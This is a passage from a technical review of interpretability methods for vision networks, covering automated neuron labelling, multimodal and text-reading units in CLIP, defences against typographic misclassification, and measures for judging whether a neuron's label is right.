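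Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, doubt that cropping is worthwhile, because Describe-and-Dissect, which uses crops, scored lower than CLIP-Dissect on the CoSy benchmark. CoSy checks whether generated pictures of a label activate the neuron more than random photographs do. But Describe-and-Dissect beat CLIP-Dissect on all four ResNets in their other test, which correlates the neuron's activations with the label's presence across a whole dataset. The evidence against cropping is therefore weak for convolutional networks. The question is still open for transformers, because Describe-and-Dissect's cropping code for ViTs had a bug, so its scores there don't show whether cropping helps.

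Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, use crops for a different purpose. Their method finds a neuron's major concepts from whole pictures and its minor concepts from crops. For n top pictures with CLIP vectors vₒ, the score of concept t is

s(t) = (1/n) Σₒ [cos(vₒ, t) − cos(vₒ, t₀)],

where t₀ is the vector for an empty template such as "a photo of". The method keeps every concept that scores above a fixed fraction of the best score. Subtracting the template leaves the order of the concepts unchanged, since it takes the same amount from each, but it makes the cut-off stricter. Suppose two concepts have average similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, and the fraction is 0.9. Both pass without the subtraction. If the template's similarity is 0.20, the scores become 0.10 and 0.08, and the second fails.

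*WWW* (Ahn et al., 2024) shows where a concept appears in a picture by adding up the activation maps of the most important neurons, weighted by each neuron's estimated contribution to the prediction. The published code covers a ResNet-50 and a ViT. The heatmap is useful, but it is made after the labelling and does not correct it. If a neuron that responds to wheels is labelled "traffic", the heatmap will mark the wheels as traffic.

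### LINE

Most of these methods choose a label using existing photographs. LINE (Zaigrajew and colleagues) instead searches for new labels and tests each one on the neuron. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, LINE gives a language model (Llama 3.1 8B) the concepts and scores so far, and the model generates a new concept. Stable Diffusion XL then generates five images of the concept, and the neuron's average activation on these images becomes the concept's score. Finally, LINE tries to generalise from the top three concepts, then returns the concept with the highest score.

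The table shows average CoSy scores for 100 neurons per model. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every generated picture activates the neuron more than every random photograph. INVERT is an older method, which here chooses its labels from ImageNet's class names.

| Model | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
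| DINOv3 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The older methods do much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet, while LINE does only slightly worse. But LINE uses pictures from Stable Diffusion XL to select labels, and the benchmark uses the same generator to score them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

The correlation test uses no generated pictures. LINE scored highest on both transformers, but its average correlations were only 0.026 for ViT-B/16 and 0.032 for DINOv3. So a label can describe something that reliably activates a neuron and still be almost useless for predicting the neuron's activity on ordinary photographs.

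The transformer units were coordinates of the final token vectors, with one number per picture, so the results don't show how well LINE would work on MLP neurons or their patch maps. LINE could easily be extended to patch maps by pooling each map into one number first. Time is the greater obstacle. LINE took 381 seconds per neuron on ViT-B/16, so the 3,072 MLP neurons of a single block would take about two weeks. It makes more sense to run CLIP-Dissect on the whole layer and save LINE for the neurons that matter most.

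### Contrastive Semantic Projection

If a neuron responds to cardboard cartons and its top pictures all show cats sitting in cartons, CLIP may well suggest "cat". A crop might not help, because the cat is inside the carton. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) look for pictures of cats that leave the neuron inactive and subtract what those pictures share with the top ones.

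For each top picture, the method finds the most similar picture, according to CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. With u and c as the CLIP vectors of the two pictures, both of length 1, it calculates

v = u − γ(u · c)c.

It then adds up the results for all pairs, weighted by activation, and chooses the text that best matches the sum. Setting γ = 1 removes the entire component along c.

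Bouanani and colleagues tested the method on two ResNets and on two sets of SAE features from a CLIP ViT-B/32, with activations averaged over all tokens. They generated pictures of each label and measured the unit's activation on them as a share of its maximum on real photographs. With ImageNet's larger list of class names as candidate labels, the method scored 57.2 per cent on one set of SAE features, compared with 53.2 for CLIP-Dissect, and 34.7 on the other, compared with 33.4. They selected the 200 units with the highest average activation in each model, so the figures may not hold for typical units. A rival method that fits labels to a unit's whole range of activations better predicted responses to real photographs.

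The method correctly changed "spider" to "spider web" for a feature whose top pictures almost all contained both a spider and a web. It wrongly changed "elephant" to "elephant tree" because the contrasting pictures showed other animals, so the subtraction removed most of the animal content. Setting γ to 0.5 fixed this.

The risk is greater when the two sets of pictures are nearly identical. In a test on skin photographs, their average similarity was 0.96. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, so small accidental differences between the pictures can determine the label. Subtracting with γ = 0.5 leaves a length of 0.56. This setting did better than full subtraction in the test, but plain CLIP-Dissect did better than both when the eight diagnoses were the only candidate labels.

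### Naming CLIP's own neurons with CLIP

All the CLIP-based methods treat CLIP as an independent check on what a picture contains. When the neuron belongs to CLIP, that check comes from the same network that is being studied. In one experiment, Bouanani and colleagues took the features from a CLIP ViT-B/16 and used a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on the same data to choose the contrasting pictures. They acknowledge that their method inherits CLIP's blind spots.

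If CLIP can't distinguish two species of bird, a neuron that responds to both will get the name of only one, and CLIP's similarity scores won't reveal the mistake. A neuron in a different network might separate the species, in which case a person could at least see that its top pictures are too narrow for CLIP's label. When the neuron is in CLIP itself, its activations and the similarity scores are both likely to mix up the two species.

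There is also a mechanical problem. A neuron in CLIP's image encoder helps to produce the vector that the method later compares with the text. Leaving aside the final normalisation and any later layers, suppose that neuron i adds its activation a(i, x) times a fixed direction d to the image vector, and that the rest of the vector is r(x). Then

P(x, t) = r(x) · T(t) + a(i, x) · (d · T(t)).

The last term rises and falls with the neuron's activation, whatever the picture shows. A concept whose text vector lies close to d will therefore tend to match the neuron, partly because the neuron raised the similarity. The match gives some information about the neuron's effect on CLIP's output, but it isn't independent evidence of what the neuron detects. This problem should be greatest for values at the class token in late blocks, which are closest to the final vector.

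Text in the image causes a related error. Because of CLIP's multimodal neurons, a picture of a mug with "dog" printed on it can have a high similarity to "dog" even if it shows no dog. A neuron that responds to dogs and one that responds only to the printed word could both get the label "dog". This can happen when CLIP labels any network, but it matters most for CLIP's own neurons, because studies of them often aim to distinguish reading a word from recognising the thing it names.

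Using a different image-text model as the judge only partly solves the problem. Both 2026 studies calculate their correlation scores with SigLIP, a similar model that also learns from images and their captions and may share some of CLIP's errors. Human masks and human descriptions of the active regions are more independent. LINE's approach also helps because it scores a label by the neuron's own response, although it can fail on concepts that the image generator draws badly. The covering test works well for writing. If the neuron's activation disappears when someone blurs only the lettering, the label should mention text.

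## Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and to written words

A CLIP neuron labelled "dog" may detect the animal, the printed word or both. Researchers first described neurons that detect both in a convolutional version of CLIP. In CLIP's vision transformers, most of the evidence about responses to written words concerns attention heads rather than neurons.

### Multimodal neurons in a convolutional CLIP

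Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described these neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They concentrated on RN50-x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose convolutional image encoder is a ResNet-50 scaled up four times, according to OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *multimodal neurons*. Each neuron is one of about 2,560 channels in the last convolutional layer. Goh and colleagues found similar neurons in other CLIP models, but the four whose neurons they display are also convolutional.

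"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares CLIP's neurons with one that neuroscientists reported in a human patient in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Neuron 244 in RN50-x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". The word has to appear in the picture, since the image encoder never receives the caption. By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but not noticeably to drawings or text.

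For each neuron, Goh and colleagues generated pictures that excite it, collected the dataset images that activate it most, and rendered English words as pictures to see which words activate it most. The rendered words give the most direct evidence that a neuron responds to writing, because each picture contains only the word.

Generated pictures are hard to interpret when a neuron has several triggers, because the search may blend them or show only one. To steer the search towards a theme such as faces, logos or text, they trained a linear classifier on a lower layer to separate pictures with that theme from ordinary ones. They then maximised

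f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))),

where g(x) is the lower layer's activity for picture x, f is the rest of the network up to the neuron, w is the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term excites the neuron. The second favours activity that fits the theme and also raises the neuron's value. Changing w gives a face version or a text version of the same neuron.

The neurons fall into loose families. The table gives examples from five of them.

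| Family | Example | Pictures that activate it | Written words that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional worlds | Spider-Man | Costumes, comics, spiders | "spider" |
| Emotions | Happiness | Smiles | "joy" |
| Regions | A country or continent | Buildings, clothing, wildlife, the region on a map | Names of countries and cities |
| Colours | Yellow | Yellow things | "yellow", "banana", "lemon" |
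| Person traits and roles | Parenthood | Children, toys, children's drawings | "mom", "dad", "parent" |

Other families cover real people, religions, art styles, holidays, brands, time periods and the number of objects in a picture. A few typographic neurons, such as one for words that end in "-ing", respond to spelling rather than meaning. Some neurons link a region with a stereotype, such as an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America.

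In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent to be interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88. Another 18 per cent were polysemantic and 6 per cent remained unexplained. These figures don't measure how many neurons respond to both pictures and words, since a neuron can be interpretable without responding to text. Failing to find a neuron for a concept also doesn't mean that CLIP can't recognise it. OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers could not find a neuron for the city.

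Spelling may also explain some of the polysemantic neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues suggest that a neuron may respond to such concepts because their written forms overlap, and then come to respond to unrelated pictures of them too, but they have not ruled out coincidence.

### Beyond the strongest responses

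For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues sampled images at many levels of activation and labelled them by hand, without seeing the activations. They labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. When its activation was above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the images were related to him. At lower levels, the neuron also responds to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

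A neuron for East Africa showed a larger change. Its strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which were much more common, came mostly from people's apparent ethnicity. A label based only on the top images would miss this more common response.

This kind of sampling measures precision, the share of images at a given activation that fit the label. It gives little information about recall, the share of all fitting images that activate the neuron. The neuron could stay inactive for most images of a rare subject, and these would be hard to find among the huge number of other images with activations near zero.

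### The link to misread objects

CLIP can misclassify an object with the name of something else written on it. When Goh and colleagues put misleading labels on ordinary objects, CLIP's answer often changed. They connected this weakness to multimodal neurons. If a word and the thing it names activate the same neuron, later layers cannot distinguish the two using that neuron alone.

This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment changed only the pictures, not the neurons. It shows that writing can outweigh the object, but not that the information passes through the neurons they describe. In a separate check on emotions, raising a neuron's activation on a blank picture made CLIP match that picture more closely to the corresponding emotion word, so at least some of these neurons do influence the output.

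### The morbidity and music neurons in a ViT

In RN50-x4, an attention layer pools the last convolutional maps into a single vector, much as a ViT's class token gathers information from the patches. The closest ViT counterparts to the neurons Goh and colleagues studied are therefore MLP neurons at the patches in late blocks, before the final attention layer. The architectures differ enough that the share of interpretable neurons may not be the same in a ViT.

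Ghiasi and colleagues found neurons for abstract themes in a CLIP vision transformer. One in layer 10 responds to morbidity, which they illustrate with a generated picture and seven of the ten ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. They also describe a "music" neuron that responds to a wide range of scenes, and neurons that seem to respond to parts of speech, such as adjectives and prepositions. They contrast these with the neurons of vision-only models, which respond to particular objects and shapes.

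If the top ten images look different but share a theme, that is good evidence that the neuron's strongest responses don't depend on one shape or colour. It is weak evidence about everything else. Ten images are 0.02 per cent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Even if they were a random sample of all the images that activate the neuron, and all ten fitted the label, the 95 per cent lower bound on the share that fit would be

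0.05^(1/10) = 0.74.

They are not a random sample, so even this bound doesn't apply to the neuron's weaker responses. There is also a selection effect, because anyone searching tens of thousands of MLP neurons will find a few striking sets of images by luck.

These images also cannot establish that a neuron is multimodal, because ImageNet may contain few pictures of the word "death" or "music". To test whether either neuron responds to writing, someone would have to show it images of the written words, as Goh and colleagues did.

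### How a neuron affects the output through later attention

A neuron's top images show what activates it, but not what the activation does. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traced the effect of MLP neurons on CLIP's final image vector. It mostly used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and repeated the main tests on a ViT-L/14.

A neuron can affect the output directly, by adding to the class token, but in CLIP these direct contributions hardly vary from picture to picture. The usual alternative is to replace the neuron's activation with its average and run the rest of the network again. This measures the total effect, but other neurons often encode the same concept and make up for the change. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore isolated one route, from the neuron through the attention heads in later blocks to the output. They call this the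 second-order effect. Leaving out the normalisation steps, for neuron i and picture x it is

φ(i, x) = Σₕ Σₚ a(i, p) · A(h, p) · [P V(h) d(i)].

The index h runs over the heads in later blocks, and p runs over all tokens, including the class token. A(h, p) is the attention weight from the class token to token p in head h, and d(i) is the vector that the neuron adds to a token per unit of activation. V(h) is the matrix that head h applies to the vectors it passes on, and P projects the result into the shared image-text space.

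The vector in square brackets is the same for every picture. Only the product of activation and attention changes, so the brightest patch in a map isn't always the most important one. If a neuron has a value of 4 at a patch with an attention weight of 0.01, that patch contributes 0.04 times the fixed vector. A patch with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.2 contributes five times as much.

To find out which layers matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 images. ImageNet accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which would be blocks 9 to 11 because they appear to count from zero. For layer 9, accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) reports about 63 per cent for the intact model. Averaging the total effects instead left accuracy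 at 52.3 per cent, which fits the idea that later layers compensate.

Each neuron has a significant second-order effect on less than 2 per cent of images. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with its average on all images except those where the effect was large, accuracy barely changed. Replacing it only on the 100 images where the effect was largest caused a significant drop in accuracy. A probing set of a few hundred pictures may therefore contain almost none on which a given neuron has a significant effect.

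### Describing the effect with texts

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect on the output, whose direction could vary from picture to picture, with one fixed direction r(i), scaled separately for each picture, plus a constant. Accuracy stayed almost the same, although for layer 9 this direction explained only 48.2 per cent of the variance in the effects. For the total effects, the figure was 11.0 per cent.

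Because r(i) lies in the space that images and texts share, a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate it:

r(i) ≈ Σⱼ γ(j) T(tⱼ).

A search algorithm picks the texts tⱼ from a large pool and gives each a weight γ(j), which may be negative. Gandelsman and colleagues tried pools of 10,000 and 30,000 common words, and one of about 28,000 image descriptions that a language model wrote. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the four strongest words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and its top images included both cars and boats. The words for neuron 4 were more coherent and included "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent".

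Four texts make a readable label but a poor reconstruction. Accuracy came close to the original only with 128 texts per neuron, and some of those may not describe the neuron. The shared space has 512 dimensions, so 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands could reproduce much of almost any direction. Running the search on random directions would show how much of the fit is specific to neurons.

Generated pictures give stronger evidence that the mixed meanings are real. Gandelsman and colleagues used the decompositions to find unrelated concepts that share neurons with a wrong class, then generated pictures of the right class that included those concepts. For five pairs of classes, CLIP misclassified between 5.3% and 22.7% of the pictures on average, more than with any of the three other ways of choosing the concepts.

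These texts describe how the neuron shifts CLIP's output, not lettering in the picture. A neuron with "yacht" in its list might be active on boats, on the painted word "yacht", or on both. The method also misses a neuron's effect on which patches later heads attend to, because the formula treats the attention weights as given.

### Segmenting objects with neuron maps

Gandelsman and colleagues also used the patch activation maps to separate an object from its background. For a class name such as "dog", they picked the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions r(i) had the largest dot products with the name's text vector, ignoring the sign. They averaged these neurons' maps, rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, and marked everything above 0.5 as the object. The table compares this method with earlier ones on ImageNet-Segmentation, which provides masks for ImageNet objects.

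| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of 200 neurons | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |
| TextSpan, which uses the direct effects of attention heads | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |

The neuron maps do best on all three measures, although their lead over TextSpan is small. This is encouraging for labelling CLIP neurons by location, because it means late MLP neurons carry usable information about where objects are. But averaging 200 of the 9,216 neurons in three layers hides errors in individual maps, so good scores don't mean that a given neuron's map is accurate.

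### A test with three pictures

A single activation value per picture can show that a neuron responds to a labelled object, but not whether it responds to the object or to the label. A patch activation map can distinguish the object from the label if they lie on different patches. To test a possible dog neuron, one could use a dog without writing, the word "dog" on a plain background, and a dog next to a sign with the word "chair". The table shows where the map should be bright.

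| What the neuron responds to | Dog alone | Word "dog" alone | Dog with the word "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal only | Dog | Nowhere | Dog |
| The written word "dog" only | Nowhere | Lettering | Nowhere |
| The animal and its name | Dog | Lettering | Dog |
| Any lettering | Nowhere | Lettering | Lettering |

The third picture is needed to distinguish a neuron for the word "dog" from one for lettering in general. It also shows whether a conflicting word interferes with the response to the animal. If the neuron's values on the dog's patches fall when the sign appears, information from the sign has reached those patches through attention.

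A sign changes the picture even when it is blank, so the response to lettering should be measured against a blank sign in the same place:

R(i) = (1/|L|) Σₚ [a(i, p; word) − a(i, p; blank sign)],

where p runs over the set L of patches with lettering, and |L| is their number. A nonsense string of the same length is another useful control. If it activates the neuron as much as "dog" does, the neuron probably responds to letters rather than to the word's meaning.

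The sign should be at least one whole patch away from the animal. This is difficult in ViT-B/32, where a sign 64 pixels wide spans only two columns of a 7×7 grid, and easier in ViT-B/16, where it spans four. The pictures should include several dogs, fonts and positions, since one odd photograph could decide the result of a single set.

Outlier tokens may form on the blank paper around a word, so a neuron that responds to these tokens could be mistaken for one that responds to text. If a neuron activates strongly on the dog in the first picture but on the sign in the third, covering the dog in the third picture will show whether the neuron's activation on the sign's patches depends on the dog.

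### Separating reading from seeing in CLIP's output

Materzyńska and colleagues studied how CLIP represents written words in its final image vector instead of in individual neurons. They first tested whether the image encoder alone, without the text encoder, could match photographs to images of their written class names. It matched 15.58 per cent correctly on Places365 and 10.58 per cent on ImageNet, against well under 1 per cent by chance. The encoder therefore connects written words with what they mean, but only loosely.

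CLIP can also read strings that have no meaning. Given a picture of a string, it found the matching text among 20,000 candidates 76.38 per cent of the time for real words and 61.77 per cent of the time for random letters. Most of this ability must therefore come from recognising letters, with some help from familiar words.

To separate CLIP's ability to recognize written words from its ability to recognize pictures, Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix W to project CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors into a smaller space. One version kept information about writing and another removed it. They trained both on ImageNet photographs with and without added words, using nonsense strings for half of the examples. A penalty, ‖I − WWᵀ‖, kept the projection close to orthogonal, so that it selected directions instead of distorting the space.

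The projection for reading worked best with 64 dimensions. The projection for ignoring text raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 per cent on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.72 to 50.37 per cent. Reading text and recognising objects can thus be largely separated at the output. But the projections use directions that mix all 512 coordinates, and they act on the network's final output, so they don't show which neurons or heads read the text.

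### Attention heads that carry written words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added misleading words to photographs and gave them to OpenCLIP's vision transformers. They trained linear classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and was above 99 per cent at the end.

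Attention layers made both kinds of information easier to extract from the class token, while MLP layers tended to make both harder to extract, so Hufe and colleagues searched only among attention heads. They placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of the class token's attention to patches went to the text. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads one at a time and kept each change that helped with misleading labels. They stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by one percentage point.

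Switching off between 4.5 and 10.1 per cent of the heads was enough, or 8 of 144 in the smallest model. This raised the smallest model's accuracy on pictures with added words from 46.94 to 66.84 per cent, but accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by roughly 8 to 30 percentage points across the five models. Hufe and colleagues also varied how much these heads attended to the patches, and misleading words became more effective as attention increased. This is causal evidence that the heads pass information about written words to the class token.

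Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found such heads without the step-by-step search. They drew random directions u in each head's output space. For each direction, they calculated how much the head's output along u would change if the class token paid slightly more attention to patch p:

A(h, p) · (v(p) − F),

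where v(p) is the amount of u at that patch and F is the attention-weighted average over all tokens. The result is large when the head already attends to the patch and the patch contains more of u than average. Heads score highly if these large values fall mainly on lettering. Liu and colleagues examined the last fifth of the blocks and selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation above the others in their layer. They then made the class token attend only to itself in those heads.

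The table gives accuracy on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with misleading handwritten notes. The Dyslexify figures are Hufe and colleagues' published results, as listed by Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Unchanged | Dyslexify | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% | 68.3% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 71.0% | 68.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% | 62.0% | 68.8% |
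| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% | 72.9% | 75.7% |

The newer method does better on four of the five models, and both methods reduce accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. The two methods score heads differently but lead to similar improvements, which makes it more likely that late attention heads are an important route by which written words affect the models' output.

### Whether neurons do the reading

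Neither study tested MLP neurons as an alternative. Liu and colleagues define the problem broadly enough to include MLPs but score only heads. Hufe and colleagues found that MLP layers make words harder to extract from the class token, but the lettering lies on the patches. A linear classifier can also become less accurate because the information has changed form, even if none has been lost.

An attention head can pass on only what the patch tokens already contain. By the time a late head attends to a sign, earlier attention and MLP layers may have combined its strokes into letters and its letters into a word. Neurons at the patches could therefore do much of the work of recognizing words, and the heads would pass on the result. This would fit the second-order route described by Gandelsman and colleagues, from a neuron at a patch through a later head to the output. It would also fit the order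 in RN50-x4, where the multimodal neurons come just before the attention layer.

Dyslexify changes only what the selected heads write to the class token, so most information about words should remain in the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues warn that writing in an image may still affect systems that use those tokens. A neuron's map could therefore stay bright on the lettering even when misleading labels no longer change the model's classification.

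One could test the neurons directly by using the three pictures to find those that respond to lettering, replacing their activations on the sign's patches with their average values, and checking whether CLIP then recognises the object. Changing one neuron at a time would probably have little effect because others encode the same concept, so the test should change groups of them together and use equally large groups of randomly chosen neurons as a control.

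## Checking that a label is right

Labelling a neuron "dog" could mean that the images that activate it most strongly show dogs, that it is active on dogs in general and on little else, or that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

### Precision and recall

Suppose that a unit's top 20 images all show dogs. In a probing set of 50,000 images, the unit is active on 1,000, and 300 of those show dogs. The whole set contains 6,000 images of dogs. The label "dog" then has

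precision = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

recall = 300 / 6,000 = 5%.

Precision here is the share of all the unit's active images that show dogs, and recall is the share of all dog images that activate the unit. Dogs appear in three in ten of the active images, compared with 12 per cent of the whole set, so the unit is more likely to be active when an image shows a dog. However, most of its active images show something else, and it is inactive on 19 out of 20 dog images. This is not visible in the top 20 images because they are only 2 per cent of the active ones.

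The threshold for "active" affects both precision and recall. A unit that is active on 1,000 images can't cover more than a sixth of 6,000 dog images, so its recall of 5 per cent is out of a maximum of 17 per cent. A lower threshold would raise that maximum but would usually reduce precision.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 whose strongest images show snow and skiing, but at lower activations many show dog-like animals. The label "snow" would fit the top images but have low precision overall. Low precision often means that a label is too narrow, as when a polysemantic neuron is labelled with only one of its meanings. Low recall often means that the label is too broad, like "bird" for a unit that responds only to birds in flight.

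### Sanity checks for the measures

Precision and recall are two of many measures of whether a label is right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 of them by writing each as a comparison between two lists. One list gives the unit's activation for every image, and the other records whether the concept is present in each image.

Two tests check whether a measure can detect a wrong label. Both start with a good label for each unit, then alter the list of images that contain the concept. The missing-labels test removes the concept from half of those images at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept to random images until it appears twice as often, as if the label were too broad. A useful measure should give a lower score in both tests. To pass, it had to do so for more than 90 per cent of units, averaged over eight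 groups of vision and language units, and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. The table gives the percentage of units for which the score fell. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so what they call "precision" is called "recall" here, and vice versa. The table uses the terms as they are used here.

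| Measure | ViT-B/16, missing labels | ViT-B/16, extra labels | ResNet-50, missing labels | ResNet-50, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.9 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Recall | 46.1 | 99.6 | 47.3 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 63.1 | 0 | 71.1 |
| AUC, as used in CoSy | 21.4 | 99.9 | 46.6 | 100 |
| Correlation, top and random images only | 98.1 | 45.0 | 85.1 | 50.5 |
| IoU | 95.3 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
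| Correlation, all images | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

The pattern is similar in both networks because its main cause is statistical. Many measures work poorly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1 per cent of images, deleting half of its labels changes accuracy by at most 0.0005. The same deletion lowers the IoU of a perfect label from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is. In the dog example, accuracy is 87 per cent, mostly because 43,300 images neither show a dog nor activate the unit. The IoU of 0.04 and the correlation of 0.08 reflect much better how poor the label is.

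The ResNet-50 test favoured IoU, because the "good" label for each hidden unit was the one with the highest IoU. In the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, where the right labels are known, IoU detected the missing labels for only 57 per cent of units, compared with 99 per cent for correlation.

The ViT units were also final-layer units, one for each class or group of classes, not MLP neurons. In a further test on these units, Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether each measure scores right labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.94, IoU 0.88 and precision only 0.08. Precision fails because "dog" scores as well as "beagle" for a unit that responds only to beagles.

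### Ratings by people

Most rating studies, like the one for CLIP-Dissect, cover only the images that activate a unit most, so they can't show whether its label fits other images. Those top images may account for little of the unit's effect on the network. When Oikarinen and Weng switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time, the 100 images that activated each channel most accounted for an average of only 1.5 per cent of its total effect on accuracy and loss.

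Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead asked people which images showed the concept, then correlated the answers with the unit's activations at all levels. Doing this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 per label. They cut the cost by choosing image x with a probability proportional to

|a(x) · c(x)| + a small constant,

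where a(x) is the unit's activation and c(x) is SigLIP's estimate that the concept is present, both measured as distances from their averages. The calculation then gives less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

Raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 images out of 50,000 show a concept, one rater would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The study therefore combined raters' answers using Bayes' rule. If an image has a 1 per cent prior probability of showing the concept, two "yes" answers raise that to only 31 per cent. Checking a label with two raters and 90 images cost $0.72.

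### Predicting activations on new images

A label should also help predict a unit's activity on images that weren't used to choose the label. Oikarinen and Weng automated this test by using SigLIP to estimate the unit's activations on new images from its label, then correlating those estimates with the real activations. For ImageNet models, they used 10,000 held-out images.

Their own labelling method, Linear Explanations, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", and fits the weights to the unit's whole range of activations. The table compares a one-concept version with four other methods, using average correlations from Oikarinen and colleagues. MAIA is a language-model agent that runs experiments on a unit, for example by editing images.

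| Labelling method | ViT-B/16, people | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ResNet-50, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.151 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.241 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.123 | 0.185 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| MAIA | 0.094 | 0.150 | 0.122 | 0.140 |
| INVERT | 0.077 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.187 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.067 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.153 |

For the ViT, human raters and SigLIP rank the methods in the same order. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranks fourth with SigLIP but second with human raters. The human ratings cover 100 units per network and have standard errors between 0.009 and 0.018, so several neighbouring ranks could easily change.

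SigLIP's scores may be biased towards Linear Explanations, because a smaller SigLIP model chose those labels. But a version that chose its single concept from ImageNet's class labels still scored 0.270 on the ViT, well above CLIP-Dissect. Even with several concepts per unit, the average correlation was only 0.35 for ViT-B/16, 0.22 for ViT-L/32 and 0.38 for ResNet-50. A correlation of 0.35 means the labels account for about 12 per cent of the variation in a unit's activity.

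The ViT units were MLP neurons in the last block, read only at the class token. That is sensible for this block, but the ranking therefore doesn't show which method works best on patch maps. Network dissection and MILAN scored only 0.034 and 0.019 on these neurons with SigLIP. Both methods need a map, and the study gave them the class-token value copied to every position, so their low scores aren't evidence against using masks on real patch maps.

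### Generating images from the label

*CoSy*, the benchmark on which LINE did well, tests a unit on generated pictures of the label, so it needs no labelled photographs. It averages the unit's map for each image into one activation value, then compares the generated pictures with ordinary photographs using two scores. The AUC is the share of pairs, each made of one generated picture and one photograph, in which the generated picture activates the unit more. The other score is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of images, divided by the standard deviation of the activations for the photographs.

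The method separates right labels from random ones well. For 50 output units of ViT-B/16, the average AUC was 0.99 with the true class and 0.49 with a random class. For ResNet-18, the figures were 0.98 and 0.47. In practice, though, wrong labels are often close to the right one, which makes them harder to detect.

CoSy mainly tests recall. If generated dogs affected the example unit as real ones do, and one counted only whether each picture activates it, the AUC would be

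0.5 + (0.05 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.515,

where 0.05 is the share of dog pictures that activate the unit and 0.02 is the share of all photographs that do. CoSy would therefore expose this label. But a unit that is active on every mammal would score 0.9 for "dog" if a fifth of the photographs showed mammals. This is why the AUC fails the missing-labels test, as does CoSy's second score. Switching to IoU or correlation wouldn't solve the problem, because CoSy counts every ordinary photograph as lacking the concept, even if it shows a dog.

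The table gives the average AUC for 50 units near the end of each network.

| Network | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
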